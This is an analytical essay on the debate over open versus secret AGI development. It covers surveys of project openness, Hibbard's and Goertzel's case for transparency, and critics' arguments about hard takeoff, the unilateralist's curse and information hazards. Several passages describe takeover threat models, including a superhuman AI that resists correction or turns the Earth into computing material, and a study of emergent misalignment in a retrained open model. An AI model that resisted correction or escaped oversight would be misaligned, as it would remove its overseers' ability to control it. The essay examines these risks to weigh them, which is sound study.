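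In 2020, 33 of the 72 active projects (46%) had open code, 5 supplied it on request and 34 had none that the researchers could find. The open share was also 46% in 2017, when 32 projects were open, 3 restricted and 35 closed. These 2017 figures include 25 projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues discovered after the original survey. Among the 45 projects in that survey, recoded by the 2020 rules, 25 (56%) were open, 3 restricted and 17 closed.

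The share of projects with open code fell between the two surveys because the search improved. Of the 33 projects that appeared in both surveys, 21 had open code in 2020, compared with 12 of the 39 new to the second survey. Most of the new ones were small private companies, and a search of Crunchbase turned up 14 projects. The first survey had relied more on academic publications, so it found the projects most likely to share their work.

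Openness varied a good deal with the type of institution:

| Where the project was based | Projects | Open code | On request | None found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 39 | 14 | 1 | 24 |
| University | 15 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| No institution | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Company with public shares | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Government | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Four projects appear twice in the table because they belong to two types of institution. Soar, for example, belongs to both a university and a company. Almost three-quarters of the university projects were open, compared with little more than a third of those in private companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that companies may have kept their code private for commercial reasons, while academics tended to collaborate more. Between 2017 and 2020, the number of projects based in universities fell from 21 to 15, often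 because the person in charge had changed jobs or retired, while the number in private companies rose from 32 to 39.

Few projects explained their choice. The developer of MARAGI, a one-person project, wanted to "democratize access to AGI" and published his code. DeepBrainz, an Indian company, also argued for making code available to everyone, but its GitHub page for AGI contained no code. Big Mother, a British nonprofit, shared material with its members, hoping to build a community. The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, had publicly worried that armed forces might use open code to do harm. It gave additional resources to people who requested an account.

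### Open code and attention to safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues also coded what each project had published about the safety of AGI. "Active" projects had made some dedicated effort, and "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem without working on it. "Dismissive" projects rejected the concern. For more than half, the researchers found no position at all. Their entries for individual projects and their overall totals make it possible to compare safety with openness:

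| Source code | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | No position found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 33 |
| On request | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| None found | 5 | 6 | 1 | 22 | 34 |

Sixteen of the 33 open projects (48%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 11 of the 34 closed projects (32%). These figures don't support the idea that the people who released AGI code simply ignored the risks, but they are also weak evidence that open projects were more careful. The gap would have almost disappeared if the researchers had coded five of the open projects differently. The researchers also relied on public statements, and a project that publishes its code probably publishes more about everything else, including safety. They would have coded a secretive company with a good safety team as having no position.

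The criteria for the "active" category were also quite loose. Cyc qualified because it can explain its conclusions, which its developers said would lead to greater trust. Susaro, a small company with no public code, qualified partly because it promised systems that would be almost impossible to make unfriendly. Its founder had dismissed a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios as incoherent. By contrast, the Russian programmer Ilya Shishkin wrote that an AI would quickly see through any attempt to instil values in it, and that people could only hope it would take pity on them. He had still published his code, and his project was classed as moderate.

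### Had the debate about publication changed anything?

By 2020 AI researchers were debating disclosure norms, often called "publication norms". Fitzgerald and colleagues compared the number of open projects in 2017 and 2020, found no significant change, and concluded that the debate had not yet had much effect on AGI research.

Of the 33 projects in both the 2017 and 2020 surveys, only one changed its category of openness. NNAISENSE, a Swiss company co-founded by the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, went from closed to open. None of the others withdrew all its code. If fear of misuse had persuaded several established projects to close completely, the surveys should have shown it.

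The survey could not have detected whether projects had begun to withhold only some of their work. A laboratory that had released ten programs by 2017 and then kept a much more capable system secret would count as open in both 2017 and 2020, because the old programs were still available. Yet a cautious developer would be most likely to hold back only its most capable or dangerous work. The survey therefore shows that projects had not abandoned open code, but not whether they had become more careful about what new code they released. It was also early to test the argument's influence, since the researchers collected most of their data between June and September 2020 and accepted activity from as far back as 2018.

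The true share of open projects was probably below 46%. Six of the projects in the 2020 survey had been active in 2017 without any public presence, and none of the six had open code. The researchers estimated that about as many might have been hidden in 2020. Secret military or government work would also be missing from the count. But the researchers' English-language searches may have missed some open projects too.

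A count of projects also gives a hobbyist the same weight as a large laboratory. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer. The four largest were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers classed the Human Brain Project as restricted and the other three as open, so none of the four was completely closed. But these classifications depended on judgements about which code was related to AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI counted as open because of code they had released online. The Chinese technology companies Baidu and Tencent had also released software, but the researchers decided that it was not AGI code and classed both as closed. They warned that others might reasonably classify the same material differently.

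The survey's most serious gap is deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and researchers disagreed about whether the technique could lead to general intelligence. The survey therefore excluded Google Brain, one of the largest AI laboratories of the time, but included several projects each run by one person in their spare time. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning. Their figures describe the openness of people who called their work AGI in 2020, and are much less informative about the laboratories that were training the largest neural networks.

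## Why did the founders expect open development to be safer?

Bill Hibbard, Ben Goertzel and their colleagues distrusted any small group that might control a powerful AI in secret, and they expected a large community to find more of the system's faults. Experience with open-source software only partly supports that expectation. Publishing a design also does little by itself to restrain whoever owns the computers that run it.

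### Builders as agents for humanity

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made his case in *Open Source AI* (2008), a paper for the AGI-08 workshop. He predicted that machines much more intelligent than people would do every job more efficiently, enrich their owners and leave most other people unable to support themselves. Writers usually described the danger as AI against humanity. Hibbard thought it was also important to stop a small group from using AI to rule everyone else. His argument for open designs runs as follows:

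1. The people who design superhuman AI, or control the money for it, will affect everyone's lives more than the makers of any earlier technology did. They therefore act as agents for all of humanity, "whether they like it or not".
2. Any agent, such as an elected official or a company director, may put their own interests ahead of those they represent. With so much at stake, AI builders will face an intense temptation to do this.
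3. Transparency is an essential tool against corruption, because it lets people see what their agents are doing.
4. AI builders should therefore work in the open, which includes publishing their designs as open source.

Hibbard accepted that secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons had arguably benefited humanity, but he thought AI was different. An elite that used those weapons would destroy part of the economy it depended on and lose its legitimacy, so it had good reason to hold back. If it used AI selfishly, it would keep its economy and gain power, and it could also use the AI to stop anyone else from building one.

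The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because nobody appointed the AI builders to represent humanity, whereas a company director becomes an agent by accepting the job. Hibbard conceded that neither the law nor public opinion recognised such a relationship, and he wanted both to change. One could defend him by saying that people who impose large risks on others owe them something even without a contract, but that duty may be only to avoid harming them, and governments often enforce such duties through inspectors without making companies publish their designs.

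Transparency also works best when people can act on what they learn. Shareholders can vote out the directors if a company's accounts are damning, but citizens who find evidence of wrongdoing in source code can only complain unless the law provides a remedy. The code may also look harmless even if the owner is using the system to manipulate voters. In his later writing, Hibbard asked developers to disclose what their systems were used for as well as how they worked.

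### Many people searching for errors

Hibbard also thought that outsiders would help find mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (SIAI), hoped to design an AI with a proof that it would stay friendly to humans as it changed. The AI researcher Shane Legg had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that an AI's intentions would remain friendly. Hibbard rejected this answer because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world.

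Hibbard's objection seems too quick, since a programmer can prove that a chess program will choose only legal moves without proving that it will win. But his case for openness doesn't depend on the objection. If nobody can prove a design safe, he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine it. Even with a proof, other people need to look for errors in it and check that the design meets its conditions.

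The idea has a well-known slogan in software, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). Raymond named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. His longer version there refers to a large enough group of testers and co-developers instead of "eyeballs".

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how long security flaws lasted in 11 popular open-source projects. For 5,914 flaws, it estimated the time between the change that introduced the flaw and the change that fixed it, using a method validated on cases where both dates were already known. Flaws lasted about four years on average, ranging from about two years in the browser Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

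The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws that last longer than t years is e^(−t/m), where m is the average lifetime. With an average of four years, half the flaws last at least 2.8 years and about 8% last more than ten. The study includes only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it doesn't measure how many remain. It is good evidence that public code can contain serious flaws for years, but it doesn't show that secret code is any better, because it has no closed-source projects for comparison.

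Other evidence is more favourable to Hibbard. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and nine years of flaws in the browser Firefox. Both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Yet in 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known mainly for its security.

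The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious and confirmed 1,094. This supports Hibbard in one respect, because outsiders could search all this code without asking permission, but attackers with a similar model could do the same. Anthropic's partners also found thousands of serious flaws in their own software, so the results do not show that open code is less secure.

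Once flaws are found, developers still have to investigate and fix them. By May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had fixed 75, although many were still within the usual 90-day period. A contributor from OpenSSL wrote in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the project had received just over 400 reports in a year, of which 43 led to a published vulnerability. Its engineers had to investigate the others too. Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read data from a server's memory, had already shown in 2014 how few resources the project had.

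Other projects have the same problem. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source bug reward programme on 1 October 2026 after a surge of invalid reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anyone can look for faults in public code, but the project still needs skilled people with time to repair them.

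### Searching a trained network

The argument is weaker for a neural network, because nobody can read its weights to find a bad goal. People who download the weights can test the model's answers, study its internal activity or retrain it, but all of these take skill and computing power. Even the developers may find this difficult. McGill University (2025) reported that in July 2025, 40 researchers, including some at Meta and OpenAI, warned that people might be losing the ability to understand or monitor how advanced AI systems "think".

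Still, outside researchers have learned useful things from open models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues retrained a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on bad medical advice, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to this behaviour, and suppressing that pattern made the harmful answers much rarer, even in versions of the model retrained on other kinds of bad advice. This required access to the model's internals, which companies do not normally give to customers of hosted services.

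Work of this kind, like the OLMo experiment on how a model memorises and forgets facts, is probably the best evidence that outsiders can learn something from open models. But these experiments explain particular behaviours, and neither could show that a whole model was safe.

Developers can also publish weights without much explanation. Meta offered Llama 4 models for download, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for the flagship. Outsiders could experiment on the downloadable models but knew less about how Meta had made them.

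### Cooperation in politics

Hibbard also argued that governments would have to regulate AI and that open designs would make the political debate less hostile. People would be reassured if experts they trusted could take part. He found SIAI's position puzzling, because its long-time leader had expressed contempt for politics while insisting that AI needed strict constraints. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if governments didn't.

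His evidence came from releasing Vis5D in 1989, which he described as the first open-source system for 3D visualisation. His fears about the release never came true. Its users were generous and had no serious quarrels on their mailing list, while users of a proprietary system in his department trusted one another much less. He called this evidence anecdotal, which seems right. Rival governments have little reason to fight over visualisation software, and people might not feel reassured if anyone could copy a dangerous AI.

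### Distrust of closed projects

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked together at Novamente and on OpenCog, were more cautious than Hibbard in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They believed that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They thought the open approach was "probably preferable", but described this as an intuition and did not try to prove it.

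The founders were sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are "genuine saints". They also thought a closed project would get less criticism, because outside programmers could not look for errors in its code and outside theorists could not find flaws in its design. They doubted that secrecy would keep an AGI out of bad hands, since someone might subvert the group's leaders, outsiders might take the work by force, or a member might defect after a quarrel or in search of power.

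These are real weaknesses of secrecy, but an open project has no obvious solution to them. It avoids theft only by making its work available to everyone, including potential thieves. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists could copy an open project and develop something dangerous. They noted that such groups had made little use of other dangerous public knowledge, but said nobody could measure how much protection this offered. They thought it impossible to weigh the arguments rigorously, and wrote that neither approach was a panacea.

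Goertzel later argued in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that the choice between openness and secrecy depends on what the first AGI is like. If it uses one simple trick that gives a huge advantage to anyone who knows it, there is a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret, assuming we trust the people who know it. If it combines many complicated parts, a large and varied community has more to contribute. Developers would also need years to improve such a system, and big companies lose employees and are bad at keeping secrets for that long.

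The basic design of large language models is fairly compact and widely known, but the data and computing needed to train them are expensive. A departing employee can explain a method to a new employer without being able to hand over the trained system. Goertzel said he had no "simple, knockout argument" for openness, but he thought the supposed knockout argument against it was an illusion.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

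Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals were to:

1. build AGI systems that can acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge, including rules, habits and empathy;
2. teach them ethics through rich interaction suited to their stage of development;
3. give them stable goals arranged in a hierarchy;
4. keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved;
5. connect AGI closely to the "Global Brain", meaning the whole network of people, computers and the internet;
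6. help people with very different views to reach agreement;
7. create a community of AGIs that support one another;
8. advance AGI software and ethical theory together;
9. develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

A closed laboratory could follow some of this advice, such as giving its system stable goals. Openness matters most for the proposals that involve the public or rely on inspection. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to use the internet to collect people's values and turn them into an AGI's main goals. People with opposing views would explore possible futures together until they found a combination in which each could recognise the essentials of their own position, because averaging everyone's opinions would not be enough. A closed project could run the same exercise, but participants would have to trust it to use the result.

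In OpenCog, programmers can write goals explicitly and outsiders can read them. A company that trains a neural network can publish the goals it intended, but that does not prove that training produced them. Members of the proposed community of AGIs would correct any system that began to misbehave. Goertzel and Pitt thought this would work better if the systems could easily inspect one another's minds, which favours explicit knowledge, such as Cyc's written facts and rules, over trained networks. They admitted that the community could not protect anyone if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

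Their proposal to advance software and ethics together included a possible "AGI Nanny", a system that would police the world and prevent premature work on more advanced AGI. They recognised that one team might build the Nanny from OpenCog's code while another team, helped equally by the same open code, built a rapidly self-improving AGI first.

The advice to build AGI sooner was meant to slow the most dangerous stage. With better computers and programming tools, later developers could turn the same ideas into a working system more quickly. Starting early, while progress was slow, would give researchers time to revise their ethical theories as they learned from real systems. If careful developers waited, people with little interest in ethics could use more powerful computers to rush ahead.

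Goertzel and Pitt's argument for early development depends on researchers learning something about later systems from early ones. OpenCog never became capable enough to reveal much about how an advanced AGI would behave. Early work also speeds up later work, and careless developers can use it too if it is published. The advice also calls for caution because Goertzel and Pitt were recommending what their own project already did. Their concern about waiting was still reasonable, since careful developers cannot stop computers from improving.

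### The petition for transparency

By 2015 Hibbard was more worried about large internet companies. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), he argued that competition would push them to keep their work secret, and called for a balance between their interests and the public's. In March 2016 he, Goertzel and Nick Baladis, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched a petition. Staff at iCog Labs, an Ethiopian company that contributed to OpenCog, put it online.

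The petition, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to support making the development and use of advanced AI as open and transparent as possible. It did not propose a particular law or specify what companies had to publish. In an accompanying article, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues argued that transparency would let computer scientists look for faults, expose hidden persuasion and military uses, and warn the public when competitors took risks to get ahead. They added that people in poorer countries could adapt open systems to local needs without waiting for a company to find it profitable. They acknowledged that closed projects had much more money, computing power and staff.

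Victoria Krakovna objected that the petition combined two different demands. In *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), a discussion on the campaign's mailing list, she supported transparency about what AI is used for and how it works. But she thought open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if the code had bugs or lacked safeguards against misuse.

Hibbard replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) with the example of Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. He argued that open source would help the public check such claims. The example also supports Krakovna, because researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road, without the source code. Publishing the code would have made the deception harder only if the cars ran the published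 version.

Hibbard continued the campaign after the petition. In 2017 he refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI development, because they required transparency only in narrow cases, such as explaining a harm or a judicial decision.

### Who owns the computing power?

Hibbard wanted openness so that the public could supervise the owners of large AIs. He did not expect open code to give everyone an equally powerful AI. In his 2016 reply, he predicted that only a few institutions would have enough computing power for the first human-level systems. Those systems would earn money, which would pay for more intelligence, so a few large AIs would probably shape the world.

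Hibbard (2017) also answered the fear that criminals would use published algorithms. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* quoted Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who said that data was the real barrier to competitors and that better algorithms gave a lead of only about a year. If Ng was right, published algorithms would not help criminals much, but they would not give the public much power either. The answer also does not cover published weights, because anyone who downloads them benefits from data and computing that somebody else paid for.

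Goertzel was more hopeful, and thought an open AGI movement could beat the big companies much as Linux had in some areas. But training one of the largest neural networks takes a data centre, while a Linux programmer can do useful work on an ordinary computer. An open design may even strengthen the company that published it. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) recognises that openness allows independent oversight but warns that technology giants can use it to entrench their own power.

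Hibbard's best reply is that openness would work through public pressure. He hoped that good engineers would refuse to join secret projects and that governments would stop such projects. He thought governments could detect a large project by its use of processors and electricity, and by the contact with the world that it would need in order to learn. The owners of the largest computers might then be constrained by the law and their employees, but publishing a design would only help governments and employees decide when to act.

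### Auditors or everyone?

In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent*, Hibbard (2023) wanted developers to publish their source code, design documents and training procedures, along with the goals and instructions that owners give their systems. Countries would deny internet access to any AI system that communicated with the public without meeting these conditions. He rejected the alternative of letting independent auditors inspect AI systems and keep the details secret, because companies often gain influence over the people who are supposed to regulate them.

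His objection to auditors follows from his 2008 argument, because an auditor is another agent who may also put their own interests first. A company that pays its auditor can look for a more lenient one next year, and if the findings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor did the job properly.

But auditors, unlike the public, can examine confidential data, visit a data centre and check that the system in use is the one the company described. They also have time set aside for the work. Hibbard claimed that public analysis would be thorough, but the experience of OpenSSL suggests that this depends on who has the time and money to do it. A well-funded auditor with full access could easily be better at finding faults than a large public that mostly isn't looking.

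Auditors are a weaker substitute for open development when the public doubts the people in charge. A government could reduce that problem by choosing the auditors itself, paying them from a fee on all developers and publishing their findings. Developers would also have to disclose what their systems are for, as Krakovna wanted, while keeping dangerous code private. People would still have to trust the government, and Hibbard did not think humanity should trust any small group that much.

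## Why did critics expect open AGI to be dangerous?

Anyone who can read an AGI's source code to look for errors can also run it, with or without changing its goals. Critics at the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and among its online followers therefore feared that if developers published a working AGI, the least careful person with a copy would decide when to launch it. Their case is strongest if AI can suddenly become far more capable and if a good design is all that people need to build it. So far AI has advanced more gradually and needed much more computing power than many of them assumed.

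### Reading the code and running it

The American magazine Reason (2007) described SIAI's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. About 600 people attended SIAI's Singularity Summit that year, where one question was whether such an AI might turn the Earth, including its people, into material for computing. An AI could do this without hating people if it had a goal that conflicted with their survival and enough ability to pursue it.

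People who shared this worry argued about openness on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, and later on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. In one early LessWrong discussion, a critic argued that a team with a nearly finished AGI could decide alone whether it had taken enough precautions, but only if it kept the code private. If it published the code, every group with a copy would make its own decision, and the hastiest would launch first. Some groups might also change the system's goals to suit themselves. The critic preferred to let trustworthy people study the code somewhere they could not copy it, but even that seemed risky, because thieves and spies would then know that the AGI existed.

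A defender of openness replied that shared code would stop any one organisation from getting far ahead. If the people in charge of an open project behave badly, programmers can also copy the code and start an independent version, as the developers of LibreOffice did when they stopped trusting the software company Oracle. The critic answered that having a better program of your own does not stop other people's programs from harming you. The defender thought a better program would at least help you protect yourself.

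The critic thought openness could keep the balance of power only if four things were true, and gave a rough probability for each:

- AI never makes a sudden leap in ability (40%).
- No badly behaved group combines the public code with secret improvements (20%).
- The competing AIs stay in a stable balance at every stage (5%).
- Nobody can make an AI more capable by making its goals less stable (50%).

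If these were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.2%. The numbers were guesses, though, and multiplying enough guesses together makes almost any plan look hopeless. A secret project also needs several things to go right, since it has to stay secret, stay ahead, have good intentions and design the AGI correctly.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

In December 2015 a group of technology investors and researchers announced OpenAI. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said it would make its work available to everyone. Altman expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people together restrain criminals. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which became the best-known statement of the critics' case.

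Alexander imagined a group of worried citizens in the 1920s who wanted to stop any one country from monopolising nuclear weapons. They invented a bomb that anyone could build from a Model T Ford engine, and posted the instructions to every household. If a builder made a mistake, the bomb would destroy the hemisphere it was in, and both hemispheres were gone within a week.

He thought the usual worry, that a villain might use a powerful AI, was too optimistic because it took for granted that someone could control the AI. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Dr. Good can win only if most of the best researchers join him and give him a large lead. If he publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download it and launch an AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

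Alexander's argument relied on a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from modest to vastly superhuman intelligence. He said evolution took 20 million years to get from cows with horns to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. He suspected that researchers might need only a few basic principles, perhaps enough for an AI as clever as a cow, and could then add simulated neurons until it surpassed humans. They might learn little about the superhuman system from testing the cow-level one, and the superhuman system could resist any attempt to correct it. Developers would need to do a lot of careful work before the jump, and publication would let someone else go ahead without doing that work.

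He then asked what harms openness was supposed to prevent. If a company monopolised AI, competitors might overtake it, as Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft, or the government might break it up. AI could let its owner defeat an army before anyone could respond only if progress were extremely fast, and publishing the design would be most dangerous in that case. He concluded that OpenAI was risking human extinction to avoid much smaller harms.

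This dilemma is a problem for Altman's argument, but Alexander understated the benefits of openness, partly because he trusted governments. In his 2016 reply, Hibbard wrote that AI is so complex that its makers could easily gain influence over their regulators. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good really was good. Even without a hard takeoff, a company could become too powerful over several years while the government looked on or helped.

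### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed how the same problem can arise among people who all want what is best for everyone, so the critics' argument doesn't depend on a Dr. Amoral.

Suppose n groups each have the design for a dangerous AGI, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging that it is safe to release. Each group withholds the design with probability 1 − p. If their judgements are independent, all of them withhold it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one releases it is:

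P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the probability that the design is released is 5% with one group, about 40% with 10, and about 79% with 30. The risk rises even though each group is as careful as before, because only one has to make a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

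Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. The governments that knew the secret had all chosen to keep it. The staff believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy, which is close to Hibbard's reason for wanting open AI. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publication had been a mistake.

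Publishing an AGI can also increase n, the number of groups able to launch it. Perhaps 30 groups could launch it before the release, but afterwards anyone with a copy and enough computing power could. If 1,000 groups could run the system and each independently had a 0.1% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one launched it would be about 63%.

These figures hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same papers and use the same tests. Suppose every group relies on one safety test with a 4% chance of wrongly clearing the system, and each group's own independent mistakes raise its total chance of error to 5%. The probability of a release is then about 14% with 10 groups and 30% with 30. If the groups shared all their mistakes, it would be 5% for any number of groups.

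Groups can also reduce the risk by deferring to one another. If 10 groups with independent judgements vote, and release the design only if at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 40% to about three in a million. Voting works well only if the groups have different sources of information. With the shared safety test, the chance falls only to about 4%, because a faulty result misleads every group at once.

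A group that can't consult the others can still allow for the curse. If it is more enthusiastic about release than anyone else, it has probably overestimated the benefits. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, expressed the correction with Bayes' theorem:

P(V | win) = P(win | V) × P(V) / P(win)

Here V is the true value of acting, and "win" means that the group's estimate is the highest. The group should act only if V is still likely to be positive given that it wins. In the paper's example, true values and errors both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A group on its own should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two groups and to 1 with four. Real developers rarely have numbers like these, but they can demand stronger evidence before they release something their competitors have chosen to withhold.

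### When one group can block something good

If every developer can veto publication, the same mathematics leads to too few releases instead of too many. Suppose 10 laboratories agree to publish a safety technique only if all of them consent, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is a 40% chance that they withhold a useful technique. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any one of five countries can veto a resolution.

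They also conceded that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the war in Vietnam was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to the papers probably disagreed with leaking them. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, an early advocate of handwashing by doctors. It argues that most people already face strong pressure to conform. But people may remember dissenters who were right more than those who were wrong. The post also accepts that some matters, such as weapons technology, need special caution.

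Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, suggested a way to tell when the curse is a serious worry. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. The curse is a greater worry when nobody will catch the mistake, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belonged in all three categories. Under his test, the form of release matters because developers cannot repair copies that other people already have.

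### Information hazards

Critics worried about more than source code. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his categories apply to AGI.

An AGI's code or trained weights would be a data hazard, because people could use them directly. The principle behind the design would be an idea hazard, because a capable team could work out the details. A public demonstration would show rivals that the goal was achievable, which could help them even without an explanation of the method. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public. If well-known researchers agree that one published approach is the most likely to produce an AGI, other teams can skip a long search for it.

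By this reasoning, a cautious researcher might withhold a paper or a demonstration as well as a program. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that people who fully accepted SIAI's position should not even publish theories of how to build AGI. The reasoning also creates a problem for the critics, who may have to explain an idea to persuade others that it is dangerous. If they refuse, outsiders cannot check their judgement.

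Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard was to do nothing, because the benefits of information were so much greater. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable. He also warned that secrecy breeds corruption and that restrictions on information have often served special interests, much as Hibbard feared. His categories help a developer list the ways a publication might do harm, but not estimate how likely or serious the harm would be.

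### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay after SIAI's supporters criticised OpenCog on his blog. One of them compared going ahead with an AGI of uncertain safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel called the belief behind these comments SIAI's "Scary Idea". It holds that if people build advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety, they will probably end the human race. He could not find a complete argument for it, so he put one together from what SIAI's researchers and supporters had said:

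1. A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the AGI began with a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff would probably produce a system that did not respect people's right to exist.

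He thought the claim about random minds was plausible but unproven. He doubted that human values were fragile, because they have survived a great deal of change over history. Some LessWrong readers thought he had misunderstood this point, since their main concern was how hard it is to give an AGI the right values in the first place. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AGI had clearly shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

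Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of "friendly", which nobody has. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He preferred to make early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide what to do next, with a pause in development among the options.

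Goertzel's essay is a good reply to anyone who claims that disaster is nearly certain, but developers who put everyone at risk should arguably have to show more than that disaster is unproven. The essay is also a weaker defence of open code than of building AGI. Goertzel was much more worried that "nasty humans" would use early AGIs for massive destruction than he was about a hard takeoff. He thought such people might also rush to build a superhuman AGI. Both fears are reasons to restrict access to the code. He wrote that developers would need to guard against these people, but he did not explain how an open project could do so.

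His best argument against waiting was that delay also does harm. People die every day of diseases that advanced AGI might help to cure, and he suspected that humanity would need AGI's help to survive other dangerous technologies. The strength of this argument depends on how soon AGI would bring those benefits and how much a delay would reduce the danger.

### Hibbard on misuse and takeoff

In his 2008 paper, Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people might build harmful AIs from open code. He expected careful builders to outpace them and use their own AIs to stop the harmful ones. He argued that liberal democracies led the world in science and that their governments controlled more technology than any other institution, so they would win the race even if the design were public.

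He also expected AI to develop gradually up to human level. People would first get used to household robots and computers they could talk to, and would start to debate what was coming. Even after that, years or decades might pass before an explosive increase in intelligence, because a mind has to learn by interacting with the world. In 2016 Hibbard added an argument from biology. Larger mammal brains have more connections per neuron, so if AI works in a similar way, developers may struggle to expand a system quickly by adding neurons.

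Hibbard never fully addressed Dr. Amoral's advantage. If careful builders publish everything, others can start from the same point and skip the safety work, so the careful builders can stay ahead only through better staff or more computers. Their AIs would also have to stop every harmful AI, because a single failure might be enough for disaster. Hibbard's answer depends on defence being easier than attack, at least for the side with more resources.

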